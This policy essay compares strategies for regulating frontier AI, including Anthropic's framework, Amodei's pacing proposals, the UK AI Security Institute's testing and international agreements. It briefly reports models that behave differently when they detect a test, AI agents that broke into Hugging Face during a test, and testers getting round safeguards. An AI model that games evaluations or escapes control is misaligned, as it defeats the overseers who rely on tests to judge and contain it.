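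Resilience is hard to build quickly. Anthropic (2026) devotes half of its *Advanced AI Framework* to it and warns that the most important investments, such as disease surveillance and stockpiles, take years and can't be improvised in a crisis. Defenders may also need access to new models before attackers have it. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them, which meant that resilience depended on restricting the model. Anthropic also admits that people have worked out far fewer defences against AI systems that escape control than against biological or cyber attacks.

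Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that because defences are slow to build, work on them should begin at once, since restricting a model gives defenders only the few months before an open-weight one catches up. They have also moved closer to their opponents. In November 2025 they published a joint article with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes people losing control of AI within a few years. Both sides supported transparency and wanted governments to be able to track what the leading companies were doing. Narayanan and Kapoor also agreed that if AI as capable as people at nearly everything arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology.

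### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI without yet imposing strict rules. They assume that AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, but that nobody knows what dangers or benefits it will bring. They also think that governments will eventually have to oversee AI because of its military uses, and that the institutions to do so will take years to build.

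The strategy is "radical" because its proponents would spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving such a transition would justify a measure's cost. They apply this reasoning to public money but not to burdens on companies, which they want to keep small.

Winter and Bullock would begin by requiring companies to report information to the government. They estimate that the reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They would then add outside audits, protection for employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law, and better security for model weights. Agencies could pay experts more and keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies. Winter and Bullock would also let an agency decide which models count as frontier models. They note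 that SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs would have been out of date within months, when DeepSeek reported spending under $6 million on the final training run behind its R1 model.

Critics worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their measures only gather information or improve expertise. They left out wider emergency powers because officials can abuse them, and they cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models as an example.

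That restraint protects companies from abuse but weakens the strategy in a real emergency, because officials could see a danger and have no power to stop it. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which a legislature passes in advance but which take effect only if a defined danger appears. This is a good idea, but someone still has to define the danger beforehand. People also disagree about when the need for rules is clear. Amodei thought it was clear by June 2026, after Mythos, but five months later Londono still wanted light regulation.

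### A test of state capacity: the UK AI Security Institute

Britain has come closest to trying Winter and Bullock's strategy. The government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute says it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, some from leading AI companies. Winter and Bullock put its funding at roughly ten times that of CAISI, its American counterpart. The Institute for Progress has called for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would roughly match the British budget.

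The institute has learned a lot. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The institute had also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although this was getting harder. An expert needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. In April 2026 the institute reported that Mythos had completed a simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

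In September 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI described weaknesses in their safeguards that the British and American institutes had found and the companies had then fixed. That counts as steering on a small scale, because the tests changed the safeguards on models that millions of people use. The companies might have found some of the flaws themselves, but the outside testers evidently found things they had missed.

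The British experience also suggests that a determined government can build expertise faster than Winter and Bullock assume. The institute was testing unreleased models from leading companies about a year after it opened. But it began without legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release, and it depends on the goodwill of companies that are mostly American. If it found an unacceptable danger, it could warn the developer and British ministers, but the developer could still release the model.

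### Binding tests and the power to block

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei described transparency laws and chip controls as ways to preserve options, and argued that they were no longer enough. He wants AI rules modelled on those for aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before they carry passengers. His company's framework, published with the essay, covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

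The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Within six months of the law's passage, each would have to give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models and unredacted risk reports. The evaluator could publish its disagreements with the company. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, an agency could rate them and assign the best ones at random.

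Anthropic offers several ways to give the government power over dangerous models. An agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. But it could act only for listed reasons, such as a missing report, an evaluator with too little access, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Another option would make the agency go to court for each remedy.

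These limits respond to a real fear that a government could punish a company for political reasons. They also make the outcome depend heavily on the evaluator. If the evaluator missed a danger that the agency's own scientists had spotted, the agency could not act on it. The duty to report incidents within 15 days covers stolen weights even if nobody gets hurt, which improves on California's law, but it covers an ordinary loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Under this rule, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face a month later.

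The hardest problem is that testing is still immature. A company can show that a model failed to build a weapon in a test, but not that nobody will ever get it to do so, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly criticized OpenAI's policy proposals as "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Someone has to develop reliable tests and train qualified testers before a law can depend on them. Anthropic accepts that the profession of testing models barely exists, and suggests starting with lighter enforcement while the government pays for more evaluators. The British institute's record supports that plan, since it found real weaknesses through testing but could not prove any model safe.

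### Slowing the frontier

In his June essay, Amodei expected that AI might one day need stricter rules than aircraft do, but he didn't want to act before the evidence justified it. Within three months he was calling for a slowdown. In between, on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They assume that AI may soon do most of the research on its successors, and so become more capable faster than people can make it safe.

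Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, agree that the evidence shows rapid progress towards automating AI research, but find it less clear how much this will speed up improvements in AI's abilities. Research also needs computing power and time for experiments, which software alone can't supply. Even so, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and that companies needed to slow down so that safety work could keep up.

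His November essay sets out five principles for a law, which the technology commentator Michael Parekh summarises. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block internal training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do inside banks. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Finally, they could not train or release models above certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

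Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which staff may use a new model for safety work but not to make later models more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

An invented example shows how much the length matters. Suppose a company takes 240 days to build a new model, and each new model makes its research twice as fast. During the wait, researchers keep using the previous model. The table gives the number of days between successive models.

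| Wait | First to second | Second to third | Third to fourth | Fourth to fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 60 | 30 | 15 | 225 |
| 14 days | 127 | 67 | 37 | 22 | 253 |
| 80 days | 160 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 360 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait adds only a week to each model. An 80-day wait makes the whole sequence 60% longer, but the gaps between models still shrink, and the company finishes its fourth model before it may use the third for research. A fixed wait therefore slows the acceleration but doesn't cap the pace. To cap it, a law would also need something like Amodei's limits on ability, or a ban on finishing a new model during the previous one's waiting period. Limits on computing power and experiments would probably make real research accelerate less than in this example.

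Competition is the usual objection to slowing down. In the example, the 80-day wait sets the company back 135 days, which is longer than open-weight models currently lag behind closed ones. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, and relies on tighter export controls on chips to protect that lead. This may work for a few rounds of waiting, but the longer the pace rules last, the more they depend on those controls or on an agreement with China.

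Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models and moved staff to safety work. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay shows that a leading company can accept a short pause. But Parekh notes that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, and the company had already abandoned an earlier promise to pause.

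### Stopping, and agreeing between countries

Amodei rejects a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". Supporters of a halt reply that nobody knows how to control an AI system much more capable than people, so slowing down only postpones the disaster. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree that people can do so safely. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill would give the government sweeping control over AI and advanced computing.

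That objection is serious because a ban would need intrusive checks. Officials would have to know who has large numbers of chips and what they are doing with them, and adjust the limits as training became more efficient. Supporters answer that this would be easier than inspecting every computer, since frontier training still needs huge data centres. That is true of the largest training runs, but a ban in one country would leave others free to continue, so a lasting halt needs an international agreement that includes at least the United States and China.

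Governments are far from such an agreement. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

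The most useful step so far may be a smaller one, the hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes it in his November essay. It restricts nobody, but if the two governments are ever to agree on limits, they will first need a way to tell each other what has gone wrong.

### Whose interests the proposals serve

Many of the proposals for stricter rules come from the companies that would have to follow them. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as regulatory capture. In his testimony to Congress, Thierer quoted the line that "paperwork favors the powerful" to explain the general worry that rules favor large companies,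 which can afford lawyers, over small ones, which can't.

Other critics distrust Anthropic for the opposite reason. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build such a system first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition between AI companies is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf sees the company's self-interest as a reason for the government to write the rules, rather than a reason to reject Anthropic's rules, as Sacks does.

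Amodei argues that a company at the frontier can set an example, which competitors then copy to attract staff and customers. He calls this a "race to the top" and says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is also speeding up the race towards superintelligence, and that the example it sets still falls far short of what safety requires.

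The details of a rule are better evidence of capture than the motives of the person proposing it. Some parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as self-interest. He would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he wouldn't protect companies from lawsuits if they comply with the federal law. A company trying to shield itself would want the opposite on both points. His thresholds exempt start-ups, and a waiting period for models that advance the frontier restricts the leader more than the companies behind it.

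Other parts would favour companies like Anthropic. A power to restrict released models would be much harder on open-weight developers, because no developer can limit access to weights that people have already downloaded. Rules based on current safety tests could also favour the companies that invented those tests. Hashim's criticism of the draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately suggests that lawmakers should compare the company's public proposals with what its lobbyists ask for.

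### A dangerous ability three months before release

Suppose that on 1 March a company's testers find that a new model can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. The company plans to release the model on 1 June and believes it can add adequate safeguards by then. Under any of the strategies, the company could postpone the release immediately. The table shows what happens if it doesn't.

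| Strategy | Who else would know | Who could stop the release | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch rules | Anyone the company chose to tell | Usually nobody before harm occurred | Courts, after the damage |
| Resilience | Defenders the company warned | Nobody | No block, but some defences within weeks |
| Radical optionality | A government agency, through reports, tests or a whistleblower | The agency, if an if-then rule covered the danger | Weeks with such a rule, otherwise perhaps years |
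| Binding tests | The independent evaluator, then the agency | The agency, possibly through a court | Weeks after the evaluator's finding |
| Pacing | Evaluators inside the company | The government, which could also stop internal use | Days or weeks |

With light-touch rules, the company might submit the model to the voluntary 30-day federal review. If it did, officials would learn of the danger by about 2 May. They would then have to persuade the company or find an existing law that applied. Winter and Bullock concluded in April that a company could probably have legally released a model like Mythos without warning.

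Resilience would depend on preparations made before March. If DNA manufacturers already screened their orders, the company could tell them which sequences to watch for. Nobody could build a stockpile of protective equipment or a national system for detecting new diseases by June. But if open-weight models stay three to four months behind, anyone might be able to download one with the same ability by September or October, even if the first company never released its own, so every other strategy would still need these defences by then.

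A well-funded agency of the kind Winter and Bullock want could confirm the danger in March. But unless Congress had already passed a conditional rule, the agency would be in the same position as the British institute, with good evidence and only the power to warn people.

Anthropic's framework would give the agency power to act, but its reporting schedule could leave the agency uninformed. A company that published its last risk report in February would not owe another until August, and it would owe a detailed account of a new model only on release. The agency would therefore depend on the independent evaluator to test the model in time and warn it of any danger. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a company to notify the agency within days of finding a dangerous ability in a model.

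The evaluators in Amodei's November plan would work inside the company, so they could know about a new model almost as soon as its own staff did. A full halt, if it worked, would prevent the company from training the model. But if one company or country secretly broke the halt, the rest of the world might get no warning.

Three months is also generous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and even an evaluator in the same office might have noticed too late.
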